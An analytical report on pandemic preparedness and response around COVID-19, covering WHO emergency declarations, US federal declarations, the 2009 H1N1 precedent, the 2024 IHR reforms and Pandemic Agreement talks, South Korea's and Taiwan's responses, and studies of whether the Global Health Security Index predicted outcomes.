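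A PHEIC allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations, which countries may ignore. It gives him no power over governments and no large fund to spend. A country that goes further than the recommendations and seriously disrupts international traffic must send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

### The two meetings of January 2020

When the committee met on 22 and 23 January, China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. According to WHO (2020), members heard that the virus was spreading between people, that a quarter of confirmed cases were severe, and that chains of infection in Wuhan had reached a fourth generation. The chair, Didier Houssin, said half the members wanted to declare an emergency, as reported in Down To Earth's *Neither severity, source nor extent of virus' transmission completely known yet* (2020). Several others thought it too early because of the PHEIC's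 "restrictive and binary nature". The committee asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

A week later China had 7,711 confirmed cases. The committee counted 83 more in 18 other countries (the WHO's later chronology gives 98), and the virus had spread between people in three of them. This time members agreed that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared it one on 30 January. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2020) records that the committee believed countries could still interrupt the spread by finding and isolating cases early, tracing contacts and promoting social distancing. The committee advised against travel and trade restrictions.

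The WHO set up the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response at its members' request to review the pandemic response. The panel's report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. The panel also thought the WHO should have told countries to assume sustained human-to-human spread until evidence showed otherwise. That rule would have helped in January 2020, but it would have produced false alarms over MERS in 2012 and H7N9 bird flu in 2013, two new respiratory threats that did not spread efficiently between people.

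Disagreement at the meeting delayed the emergency declaration by about a week. That week mattered to any government ready to act, but most governments then waited nearly six more weeks.

### February 2020

The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Only a minority of countries began a comprehensive response after the PHEIC declaration, and a handful of those did so before their first confirmed case. The panel said the other countries failed to act because their governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain.

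The panel was judging with hindsight. It studied 28 countries chosen partly because their death rates were among the lowest or highest, which makes it easy to find faults in the ones that did badly. Ministers also had some reason to discount the alarm. The WHO had declared five PHEICs before COVID-19, over influenza, polio, Zika and two Ebola epidemics, and only the influenza outbreak had become a pandemic. For ministers in Europe and North America, a PHEIC had usually meant a serious epidemic somewhere else.

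This excuse weakened as February went on. The committee had told every country to prepare for imported cases, and the WHO's joint mission to China repeated the warning on 24 February. But the committee's recommendations had no deadlines, quantities or named triggers, so a government could claim to be following them while doing very little.

### Did governments wait for the word "pandemic"?

The WHO had been reluctant to use the word "pandemic" because it did not want to cause panic, according to the World Economic Forum's *Coronavirus is officially a pandemic* (2020). When Tedros did use it on 11 March, in remarks published by the WHO, he complained of "alarming levels of inaction" and added that the description did not change what countries should do. Many people later concluded that governments had ignored the WHO's earlier emergency declaration, which had legal standing, and responded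 instead to the word "pandemic", which had none.

Two studies based on the University of Oxford's record of government policies help to test whether governments waited to act until the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Oxford's stringency index scores governments from 0 to 100 on eight types of restriction, such as school closures and travel controls, and on public information campaigns. *The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) found that 125 of 148 countries had taken at least one of these measures before that date.

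Most of them had done little, however. The 74 countries that started between 13 January and 12 February had an average initial score of about 9, less than they would have earned for a single measure at full strength. Half of them took more than eight weeks to score above 80. Ma and colleagues found that most countries reached a high level only after 11 March, and inferred that the announcement that day had pushed governments to act more aggressively.

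According to *A year of living distantly* (Phillips, Zhang and Petherick, 2021), 90 per cent of countries scored 25 or less at the beginning of March, and 90 per cent scored between 45 and 95 by the end. Most had not yet recorded a death from COVID-19, so they were not simply reacting to conditions in their own hospitals.

This timing fits other explanations as well as it fits the theory that governments waited for the word "pandemic". Italy announced its national lockdown two days before Tedros spoke, and reports from its hospitals frightened governments across Europe. Spain and France followed within a week, and each closure made the next one easier to justify. Phillips and colleagues describe countries as looking at one another and "jumping on the bandwagon". Every country heard the announcement on the same day, so no comparison group can separate its effect from the effect of events in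 Italy.

Britain is a useful check because its planners had deliberately stopped using the WHO's announcements as triggers after 2009, yet its government changed course in the same week as other governments. The word "pandemic" probably added to the political pressure on governments, but an earlier announcement would probably not have had the same effect without the news from Italy.

### What the American declarations made possible

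The US health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency (PHE) the day after the WHO's decision. The president issued two more declarations on 13 March. The three declarations served different purposes, but all of them left the main decisions to others.

| Declaration | What it made available | What still needed a separate decision |
|---|---|---|
| PHE, 31 January | Emergency grants and contracts; relaxed rules for some health programmes | New money, which had to come from Congress |
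| National Emergencies Act, 13 March | Together with the PHE, waivers of federal health insurance rules, such as limits on beds in small rural hospitals | Each waiver |
| Stafford Act, 13 March | FEMA's disaster fund and staff, with the federal government paying 75 per cent of eligible state costs | What to buy and where to send it |

The boldest federal actions of 31 January did not depend on the public health emergency (PHE) declaration. The president used immigration law to bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, against the WHO's advice. The CDC used its ordinary powers to quarantine Americans evacuated from Wuhan. A separate declaration on tests even made the rules stricter for laboratories.

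The PHE gave Azar access to an emergency fund that was almost empty, and his department drew on a separate reserve of $105 million for infectious diseases. The White House did not ask Congress for more until 24 February, 24 days after the PHE, when it requested $2.5 billion. Congress approved about $8.3 billion, and the president signed the law on 6 March, 11 days after the request. HHS had feared the process would take two months.

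Azar's department could sign emergency contracts from 31 January, but an Associated Press review of federal purchases found that agencies largely waited until mid-March to place bulk orders for N95 masks. Agencies had not decided to spend the money in February, and no declaration could make that decision for them.

The Stafford Act declaration had a clearer effect. It opened FEMA's disaster fund, which HHS had expected to be unavailable. The president approved a major disaster declaration for New York on 20 March, and by 11 April he had approved one for every state, which had never happened before. States could then claim money for emergency medical care and protective equipment. An earlier declaration would have provided this help sooner, but few states had many patients in February.

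Governors and mayors issued the stay-at-home orders under state law, and the federal declarations did not themselves close anything. The White House published advice on social distancing on 16 March, which it could have done without any declaration.

### The influenza alarm of 2009

In 2009 the WHO ranked influenza threats in six phases, and its alarm had consequences attached. Phase 5 meant sustained community spread in at least two countries in one WHO region, and phase 6, a pandemic, meant such spread in another region as well. The phases described where a virus was spreading, not how dangerous it was.

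Margaret Chan, then director-general of the WHO, declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over H1N1 influenza on 25 April 2009. She raised the pandemic alert to phase 6 on 11 June, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases, and said in the same statement that she expected the pandemic to be moderate.

Many governments had tied their plans to the phases, and some had also tied vaccine contracts to them. Britain had been paying GSK and Baxter since 2007 for a guaranteed supply of vaccine once the WHO declared a pandemic. France ordered 94 million doses that summer, vaccinated fewer than six million people and cancelled 50 million of the doses.

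A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO of causing unjustified fear and wasting public money in its response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The BMJ reported in 2010 that some experts who had helped write the WHO's pandemic guidance had also been paid by drug companies. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret during the pandemic, which made the suspicion worse.

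An independent review committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg reported in May 2011. It found no evidence of malfeasance and defended much of the WHO's work, but it criticised the needless complexity of the phases, the lack of a consistent measure of severity, and the secrecy about the emergency committee. It also warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, but this warning attracted less attention than the wasted vaccine.

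Ordering vaccine early was reasonable, because a government that waits to learn how severe a pandemic is will get its doses too late. H1N1 was also deadly, with about 18,500 laboratory-confirmed deaths and between 150,000 and 575,000 estimated by a later study led by CDC researchers. The contracts were more of a problem, because several governments had no easy way to reduce an order once the danger looked smaller.

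In 2013 the WHO replaced the six phases with four and advised countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments instead of the global phase. A mild pandemic would no longer trigger expensive measures everywhere, but a global alert would no longer trigger anything automatically either. A government that did not want to act in February 2020 therefore had no automatic measures to cancel.

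The criticism probably also made WHO officials more cautious. They declared a PHEIC over Ebola in West Africa only in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies. In 2020 Tedros warned that misusing the word "pandemic" could cause unreasonable fear. The link between 2009 and the committee's split in January 2020 is more speculative, since committee members gave other reasons for hesitating.

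### A new level of alarm

Reviewers of the COVID-19 response disagreed about what needed fixing. The Independent Panel blamed the design of the IHR, which it called a conservative instrument that held back rapid action. *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), an article from the World Federation of Public Health Associations, reports that a separate review committee on the regulations put more weight on countries' failure to carry them out. The panel's diagnosis fits January, when experts hesitated over the yes-or-no choice of whether to declare an emergency, while the committee's fits February, when governments did not respond to the declaration.

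The amendments that countries adopted on 1 June 2024 respond to both. They took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. Their best-known addition is the "pandemic emergency", a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It is spreading widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of those countries' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
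- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, fair and closely coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The director-general decides whether a PHEIC is also a pandemic emergency. The January 2020 committee had asked for a level below the PHEIC, which would have let unsure members agree on a warning. Negotiators discussed such an "early action alert" but left it out, and instead added the pandemic emergency as a level above the PHEIC. The next committee to face an uncertain outbreak will therefore still have to decide first whether it is a PHEIC.

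Each country must now name a national authority to coordinate its work under the rules. A new committee of member states will oversee implementation, and a financial mechanism is meant to help poorer countries pay for surveillance and other basic capacities. These changes are less noticeable but may do more good if governments fund them.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO member states, adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It covers prevention, research, supply chains and access to medical products, and it explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. It is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex covering pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and 60 must then ratify it.

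The annex is meant to set the terms on which countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and, in return, get a share of the products that companies develop from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of their production of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. WHO members then extended the talks by up to a year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The main dispute is about enforcement. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries fear that nobody could then enforce a company's obligations, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing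 countries have good reason to worry, because rich countries bought most of the early COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. Researchers and companies are also reasonably concerned that registration and contracts could slow the open sharing that let vaccine designers start work within days in January 2020.

A session in September also ended without consensus. The open questions included the laboratories, the databases and even the definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands. In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, rejoined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The next round ended on 13 November with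 a commitment to finish in time for the May 2027 assembly (WHO (2026), in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*), though ratification would take longer.

The United States rejected the IHR amendments on 18 July 2025. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called them a threat to national sovereignty and free speech. The sovereignty objection is weak, because the WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. The free speech objection has some basis in the text, since countries must now develop the ability to address misinformation, although the amendments do not require them to censor anyone. When the American withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, the organisation lost its largest government donor and the country whose laboratories and drug companies matter most to any exchange of pathogens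 for vaccines.

### Would the new rules have changed February 2020?

The reformed rules would probably not have brought the alarm forward by much in early 2020. The director-general could have declared a pandemic emergency on 30 January, because the conditions allow for high risk as well as actual harm. But he would have had to conclude that a virus with 83 known cases and no deaths outside China was likely to overwhelm health systems in several countries. The committee had split over the lower level of emergency a week earlier, so it was unlikely to agree to the higher one. A declaration in late February or early March seems more likely, and would have come perhaps two weeks before the announcement of 11 March.

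The higher level could also make the lower one easier to ignore. If governments treated the lower level as a preliminary warning in 2020, when it was the WHO's highest alert, they will find it easier to do so now that it officially is one. If the annex comes into force, declaring a pandemic emergency will commit companies to hand over part of their production, much as declaring phase 6 activated vaccine contracts in 2009. The declaration would then have practical force, but the director-general would have a reason to hesitate and manufacturers would have a reason to lobby.

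The reforms do little about the panel's second explanation, that waiting looked less damaging than acting. National governments could change that judgment themselves by deciding in advance which steps a PHEIC over a respiratory disease will trigger. The first steps could be cheap and easy to reverse, such as placing mask orders with a right to cancel, checking that laboratories have a working test, and sending the legislature a funding request drafted years before. Even if four in five declarations proved to be false alarms, the wasted spending would be small compared with the harm from losing a month in a real pandemic.

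*Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, similarly recommends acting on incomplete evidence and arranging money beforehand, with clear triggers for its release. The triggers need to be designed carefully because they can delay payment. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that would pay poor countries in a pandemic. To protect investors, the terms ruled out any payment in the first 12 weeks of an outbreak. The bonds paid out about $196 million for COVID-19, but the conditions for payment were not met until the spring of 2020, after the virus had reached most of the countries the bonds were meant to help.

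## South Korea, Taiwan and what preparedness scores predicted

South Korea and Taiwan were already acting when the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Taiwan had activated an epidemic command centre ten days earlier, and South Korean officials had just asked private companies to make test kits. By the end of 2020, South Korea had reported about 900 COVID-19 deaths among 52 million people, Taiwan had reported seven among 24 million, and the United States had reported about 350,000 among 330 million.

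The best-known ranking of pandemic preparedness did little to predict this. The Global Health Security (GHS) Index of October 2019 ranked the United States first, the United Kingdom second and South Korea ninth. It did not score Taiwan, because it covered only countries that are party to the International Health Regulations. Researchers have found some evidence that the index measured the wrong things, and some that early death counts were a poor test of it.

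### What South Korea changed after MERS

In May 2015 a South Korean businessman fell ill after a trip to the Middle East and visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. The outbreak that followed infected 186 people and killed about a fifth of them. Five patients caused 153 of the infections (Kim, 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*). Most of the spread happened inside hospitals, and for more than two weeks the government refused to name them.

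There was no vaccine or drug for MERS. Health workers ended the outbreak by tracing contacts, isolating patients and quarantining people who had been exposed. South Korean officials concluded that they needed to find infected people faster, and most of the reforms served that purpose.

South Korea's parliament required officials to publish information about an outbreak, including where patients had been. Contact tracers could now obtain mobile phone locations, card payments and travel records without a court order. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) received more authority and an operations centre staffed around the clock by full-time epidemiologists.

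The government also borrowed emergency use authorization from the United States but limited it to medical devices such as test kits. At the KCDC's request, the drug safety ministry could let companies sell a kit without the usual review. Officials first used the procedure in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests, so they and the manufacturers had some practice with it by 2020.

The reforms were incomplete. South Korea had not yet built specialised infectious disease hospitals, and the KCDC was still part of the health ministry, according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*. The KCDC became a separate agency only in September 2020.

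### From a drill to a working test

On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists held a tabletop exercise about a family that catches pneumonia on a trip to China, where an unknown disease is spreading. They suspected a new coronavirus and worked out how to identify the pathogen and test for it. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the KCDC had used the resulting method when the real virus arrived weeks later. One of the organisers called the timing luck, but they had chosen the scenario because they judged the country less prepared for a new coronavirus than for influenza.

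On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed cases in the country, officials called representatives of more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. They asked for tests and promised quick approval. The emergency procedure opened that week, and six days later, on 4 February, health authorities could use the first authorised kit, according to *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management*. (*COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the first approval to 7 February.)

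The FDA authorised the CDC's test on 4 February, the same day South Korea authorised its first test. South Korea's advantage was that several companies were developing kits and private laboratories could use them, while most American laboratories had to wait for the CDC.

South Korea learned the value of private laboratories during the 2015 MERS outbreak. According to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, the national agency did all the testing until 30 May. Seventeen regional laboratories then joined, followed by five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, when the outbreak was near its peak. In 2020 private laboratories started testing when South Korea had fewer than 30 confirmed cases. By the end of February the country could run more than 15,000 tests a day.

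Kim attributes the difference between the two countries to the emergencies that led to their laws. The US Congress created its emergency procedure after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get drugs quickly to people exposed in an attack. South Korea created its own to diagnose patients. The explanation also fits vaccines. South Korea's procedure covered test kits but not vaccines, and the country began vaccinating more than two months after the United States. But the origins of a law cannot explain the contaminated ingredient in the CDC's test kits, and South Korea was also slow to order vaccines.

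The system faced a severe test on 18 February, when doctors diagnosed a member of a large church in Daegu. Officials eventually linked more than 5,000 cases to the church. New cases peaked at about 900 a day at the end of February and fell below 100 by mid-March, without a national lockdown. Hospitals in Daegu still ran out of beds, and some patients died at home while waiting for one. In response, the government turned company training centres into places for patients with mild illness. Fifteen of them admitted more than 3,000 people within three weeks in March, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Nobody had built such centres in advance, so even the best-known success of 2020 was partly improvised.

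### Taiwan's command centre

During a serious SARS outbreak in 2003, Taiwanese officials sealed a Taipei hospital with patients and staff inside. The next year the government set up the National Health Command Center, a permanent base for directing the response to outbreaks. It houses the Central Epidemic Command Center, which the government activates for a particular disease and which can coordinate ministries such as transport, economics and education.

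On 31 December 2019, the day the WHO learned of the outbreak, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and pneumonia. The government activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January in response to the threat abroad, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case.

Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook listed at least 124 actions by the command centre in an article in JAMA, the American medical journal, in March 2020. The list covers about five weeks from 20 January. It includes these measures:

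- The government restricted entry from affected areas and quarantined arrivals at home, using their mobile phones to check that they stayed there.
- On 27 January officials combined health insurance records with 14 days of travel history, which took them one day. Doctors could then see whether a patient had recently been somewhere risky.
- Health workers went back to patients with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for influenza, and tested them for the new virus.
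- The government banned mask exports, fixed the price, rationed sales and helped manufacturers increase production.
- The command centre held daily briefings, set rules for schools and arranged help for businesses.

The list shows how much a central body can do in five weeks when, unlike HHS, it has authority over several ministries. But the article cannot show which of the 124 measures worked, or whether a few of them prevented most of the infections. Wang and his colleagues wrote it when Taiwan had about 30 cases and no one knew how the year would end, and they did not compare Taiwan with places that had done less.

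### Plans, experience, powers or geography

Geography helped both governments. Taiwan is an island, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so almost everyone arrived through an airport or a port where officials could check them. Britain is also an island and had far less travel from China, but such geography helps only if a government decides to control its border.

Recent experience is a more convincing explanation, although it was not enough by itself. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and created a national public health agency in 2004, but still reported more than 15,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Taiwan and South Korea had turned their experience into laws, databases, laboratories and trained staff. The public had changed too. *The Evolution of Vigilance* cites a poll in which South Koreans reported following health advice more closely in 2020 than during MERS. The outbreaks led to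 the legal powers and also made people more willing to accept them, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of the powers from the effect of that willingness.

Experience also influenced which disease officials thought they were facing. At the National Academies workshop, Ali Khan said the United States approached the virus like influenza, while South Korea treated it like SARS and immediately increased testing.

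There is less evidence that written plans were decisive. South Korea's December exercise produced a testing method that laboratories soon used, which is more than most exercises achieve. The other important preparations were ones officials could use immediately, such as an approval procedure they had already tried.

Comparing the two governments also helps narrow the explanation. South Korea tested widely but barred only travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan. Taiwan tested fewer people and relied more on border controls and quarantine. Both approaches kept the first wave small, so probably neither mass testing nor a closed border was essential. Both governments started early, traced contacts and isolated infected people.

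South Korea and Taiwan both later had large outbreaks. When the virus got past Taiwan's quarantine system in spring 2021, only about 1 per cent of its people had received a vaccine dose. Deaths rose from 12 to more than 800 in about three months. This may help explain why the main cross-country study of the period, discussed below, found that Taiwan had few infections but a high death rate among those infected. In 2022 the Omicron variant, which spread much faster, overwhelmed containment. By the end of that year Taiwan had reported about 15,000 deaths and South Korea about 32,000.

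South Korea's reported death rate was still only about a fifth of the American one, largely because containment had delayed the spread of the virus until most people were vaccinated. As part of contact tracing, however, South Korean officials published so much detail about patients' movements that neighbours and colleagues could sometimes identify them. In May 2020, after an outbreak in Seoul nightclubs, some of them popular with gay men, people were afraid to come forward, so the city introduced anonymous testing.

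### The index and the early studies

NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the GHS Index with the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. They used public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding, treating patients, following international norms, and a "risk environment" that includes political stability and government effectiveness. In 2019 the United States scored 83.5 and the United Kingdom 77.9, while the average was about 40. At a press conference on 26 February 2020, President Trump presented the ranking as evidence that the United States was ready.

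The first researchers to compare the scores with COVID-19 deaths mostly found no benefit from scoring higher. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared countries' reported deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020 with their scores on the GHS Index and the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review of a country's health security that the WHO organises. Higher scores on both measures were weakly correlated with more reported deaths.

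Part of the reason is that well-prepared countries detect and report more of their COVID-19 deaths. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus reached many of them early. Markovic and colleagues (2022) considered all three explanations in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle*, a study of the pandemic's first peak.

The correlation between preparedness scores and deaths reversed over time, even among European countries with fairly similar health systems. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores had fewer deaths per head (−0.55). The virus had hit well-connected western countries first and reached much of eastern Europe later, so any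 study that stopped in mid-2020 partly measured where the virus had already arrived.

### The 2022 Lancet study

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) dealt with several of these problems. It covered 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using estimates that correct for missed infections and deaths. The estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington.

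The team separately examined infections per person and the infection-fatality ratio, the share of infected people who died. They adjusted infections for season, altitude, population density, income and likely earlier exposure to related viruses. They adjusted the fatality ratio for age, body weight, smoking, air pollution and other factors. They found no meaningful link between either adjusted outcome and 12 measures of preparedness, including the GHS Index and its parts.

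Countries where more people trusted the government, or said that most people can be trusted, had fewer infections. If the link is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13 per cent, and doing the same for trust between people would have reduced them by about 40 per cent. Neither kind of trust was linked to the infection-fatality ratio, which makes sense if trust affects whether people follow health advice more than it affects how well hospitals treat them.

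The estimates are much less certain than these percentages make them appear. About 61 per cent of the variation in infections remained unexplained, and the infection figures are also estimates from a model. For Afghanistan, the central estimate was 988 infections per 1,000 people, with a plausible range of 507 to 1,111.

### The 2023 study that found a link

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached the opposite conclusion about the index. They studied 183 countries and used IHME's estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years. To adjust for age, they calculated a ratio for each country:

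mortality ratio = excess deaths / deaths expected at US COVID-19 death rates for each age group

A country with a ratio of 2 had twice as many deaths as it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate. Higher GHS scores were associated with fewer excess deaths after this adjustment, whereas before it they were associated with slightly more, though that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. After allowing for national income, a score five points higher was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

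The result depends heavily on the source of the excess death estimates. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with figures from the WHO and The Economist, the link disappeared. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so all three organisations fill the gaps with models. The team argues that the WHO and The Economist rely too much on reported deaths, which poorly prepared countries undercount. That is plausible, but IHME's model could also assign too many deaths to countries with weak institutions.

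The income-adjusted result for the whole index also calls for caution. Its p-value of 0.0015 narrowly misses the significance threshold of p < 0.0009, which the team set because it tested 57 measures at once. However, the published confidence interval, which the team says it corrected for multiple tests, excludes zero. Three of the eight researchers worked at NTI, which helps to publish the index. This does not invalidate their work, and they reported the unfavourable results with the WHO and Economist figures, but an independent replication would be more persuasive.

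| Study | Sample | Outcome | Adjusted for | Link with higher GHS scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues | Countries worldwide | Reported deaths per million, to July 2020 | Nothing in the simple correlation | Weak, towards more deaths |
| Goldschmidt | Major EU countries and the UK | Reported deaths per head, to July 2021 | Nothing in the simple correlation | More deaths at first, fewer by July 2021 |
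| Bollyky and colleagues | 177 countries and territories | Infections per head and infection-fatality ratio, to September 2021 | Under-reporting, income and many other factors; age for the fatality ratio | None |
| Ledesma and colleagues, main analysis | 183 countries | IHME's excess deaths, 2020–21 | Under-reporting, age, income | Fewer deaths |
| Ledesma and colleagues, repeated | Same approach | Excess deaths from the WHO and The Economist | Age, income | None |

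### Why the answers differ

Correcting for under-reporting and age explains much of the difference between the early studies and the later ones. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) makes these corrections one at a time, using deaths 300 days after each country's first case and allowing for income. In the reported data, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with 3 per cent more deaths. After correcting for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 per cent fewer, and after also correcting for age, 10 per cent fewer. Only the last result approaches statistical significance.

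These corrections cannot explain why the 2022 and 2023 studies disagree, because both used IHME's estimates and accounted for age and under-reporting. A more likely reason is that they measured different outcomes. Deaths per person equal infections per person multiplied by the infection-fatality ratio. If good preparation reduced each by 10 per cent, deaths would fall by 19 per cent. A study of deaths might detect that combined effect when a study of each part separately could not. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for many more national characteristics, some of which may overlap with preparedness.

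Wealth complicates both studies because richer countries tend to score higher and could also buy vaccines sooner and pay people to stay at home. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that higher scores were associated with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but not consistently in later years. The association was also weaker among countries with similar incomes. The scores therefore probably predicted mortality partly because they reflected wealth.

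Islands are another exception. According to a briefing from the PHCC, a public health communication centre in New Zealand, higher scores had no meaningful relationship with excess mortality on islands, but strongly predicted lower excess mortality in other countries. New Zealand ranked only 35th in 2019 and had one of the lowest death rates in the world after closing its border. Analyses that combine islands with other countries can hide the link.

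### How strong is the evidence on trust?

Casey (2023), in *Covid-19: did higher trust societies fare better?*, studied mainly advanced countries up to September 2021 and also found fewer deaths where people trusted the government and one another. He found little sign that authoritarian governments did better. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* links higher trust, measured in surveys from 2002 to 2018, with lower mortality. A comparison within one country avoids some of the differences between national health systems and death records.

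Ledesma and colleagues found more mixed results. Public confidence in government was associated with slightly lower mortality, but trust in medical advice had no clear link to mortality after they adjusted for income. Trust also tends to be higher where corruption and inequality are lower, so it may partly be a proxy for effective government.

South Korea and Taiwan do not fit the trust explanation well. In the World Values Survey, only about a third of people in either place say that most people can be trusted, slightly fewer than in the United States. Their governments may have earned cooperation during the emergency by acting early and informing the public regularly, or people may have cooperated because they remembered SARS and MERS. National averages cannot show which explanation is right. Even if trust matters a great deal, a government cannot build it in the first week of an outbreak.

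### What the index can and cannot measure

Jessica Bell of NTI told the National Academies workshop that the GHS Index assesses existing capacities, such as whether a country has national surveillance and testing. It does not measure how a government behaves, and its developers did not design it to predict outcomes. That is a fair defence of the index as a checklist, which a health ministry can use to find out, for example, that it has no plan for expanding laboratories. But a single ranking of 195 countries is easy to read as a forecast, and the American president read it that way.

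The individual items in Ledesma and colleagues' study are more informative than the total score. After adjusting for income, they found no clear link between mortality and either having a national emergency plan or holding exercises. Government effectiveness had one of the strongest links to mortality. Plans and exercises may still help, because the index measures whether they exist more easily than whether they are any good, and a country can score well with an untested plan for the wrong disease.

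The index is also better at separating countries with hardly any laboratories from countries with many than at ranking the rich countries near the top. Of the 57 high-income countries in the study, the United States had the highest GHS score but only the 41st lowest mortality ratio. It did have laboratories, scientists and emergency laws, but a score based on public documents could not show that the emergency rules would keep most of those laboratories from testing patients in February 2020.

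## Why plans went unused: the cases compared

Counting a country's plans, as the Global Health Security Index does, gives little idea of what its government will do in an outbreak. Following individual plans, rules and programmes through 2020 is more informative. The table lists answers to the four questions for twelve of them. Where officials did not carry out a plan, the last column is an estimate.

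| Plan, rule or programme | Consulted? | Triggered? | Carried out? | Did it help, or would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House playbook, 2016 | Some officials knew of it; no sign that anyone ran the response with it | Yes, every stage by 13 March | A few of the listed decisions, mostly late | Probably, through earlier mask orders |
| Crimson Contagion findings, 2019 | Yes, HHS had a draft by October | No deadlines or triggers | Hardly at all before the outbreak | Somewhat, by settling legal questions sooner |
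| US Pandemic Crisis Action Plan, 2018 | Yes, HHS and FEMA revised it | Late; new edition on 13 March | In part; the White House changed the lead agency five days later | In part; keeping HHS in charge would probably have been worse |
| US emergency rules for tests | Yes | 4 February | Yes, strictly | Helped kit manufacturers but held back laboratories |
| US mask stockpile | Yes | Yes | Yes, but there were few masks to give out | Very little |
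| UK influenza strategy, 2011 | Unclear; policy matched it until 16 March | Yes | In part, then dropped | Keeping to it would probably have cost lives |
| UK emergency purchasing powers | Yes | Yes | Yes, without good information on stocks or suppliers | Supplied equipment, with enormous waste |
| WHO recommendations, January 2020 | Yes | 30 January | By a minority of countries | Probably, if governments had acted in February |
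| Washington State's emergency plans | Yes | Yes, after the first US case | In part | Yes, especially on scarce hospital care |
| South Korea's test approval procedure | Yes | Late January | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan's epidemic command centre | Yes | 20 January | Yes | Probably |
| Operation Warp Speed | No plan for it existed | Not applicable | Officials improvised it | Yes, thanks to earlier research |

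Officials from Washington State, where doctors found the first US COVID-19 case, described their experience at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Coordination, Government, and Leadership* (2023). Kathy Lofy, then the state health officer, said her colleagues had spent nearly ten years on guidelines for hospitals that run out of beds or equipment, and were glad to have them in 2020. Other parts of the planning failed. The state plan provided for a policy group of agencies and private companies, but the governor's team made the big decisions without it. Health officials in Seattle had no plan for a new, poorly understood respiratory virus, and they relied more on people they already knew than on documents.

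### What went wrong

The common summary that the plans existed but nobody acted on them fits three of the twelve rows well: the White House playbook, the Crimson Contagion findings and the WHO's recommendations. In each case, officials had usable advice in time but did little with it.

Replacing a plan is different from ignoring it, and can be sensible. The National Security Council said that newer plans had superseded the playbook, but the White House then overrode the newest of those plans by putting FEMA in charge. Pete Gaynor, then FEMA's administrator, told the National Academies workshop that his agency had used "bits and pieces" of its many plans and mostly adapted as it went.

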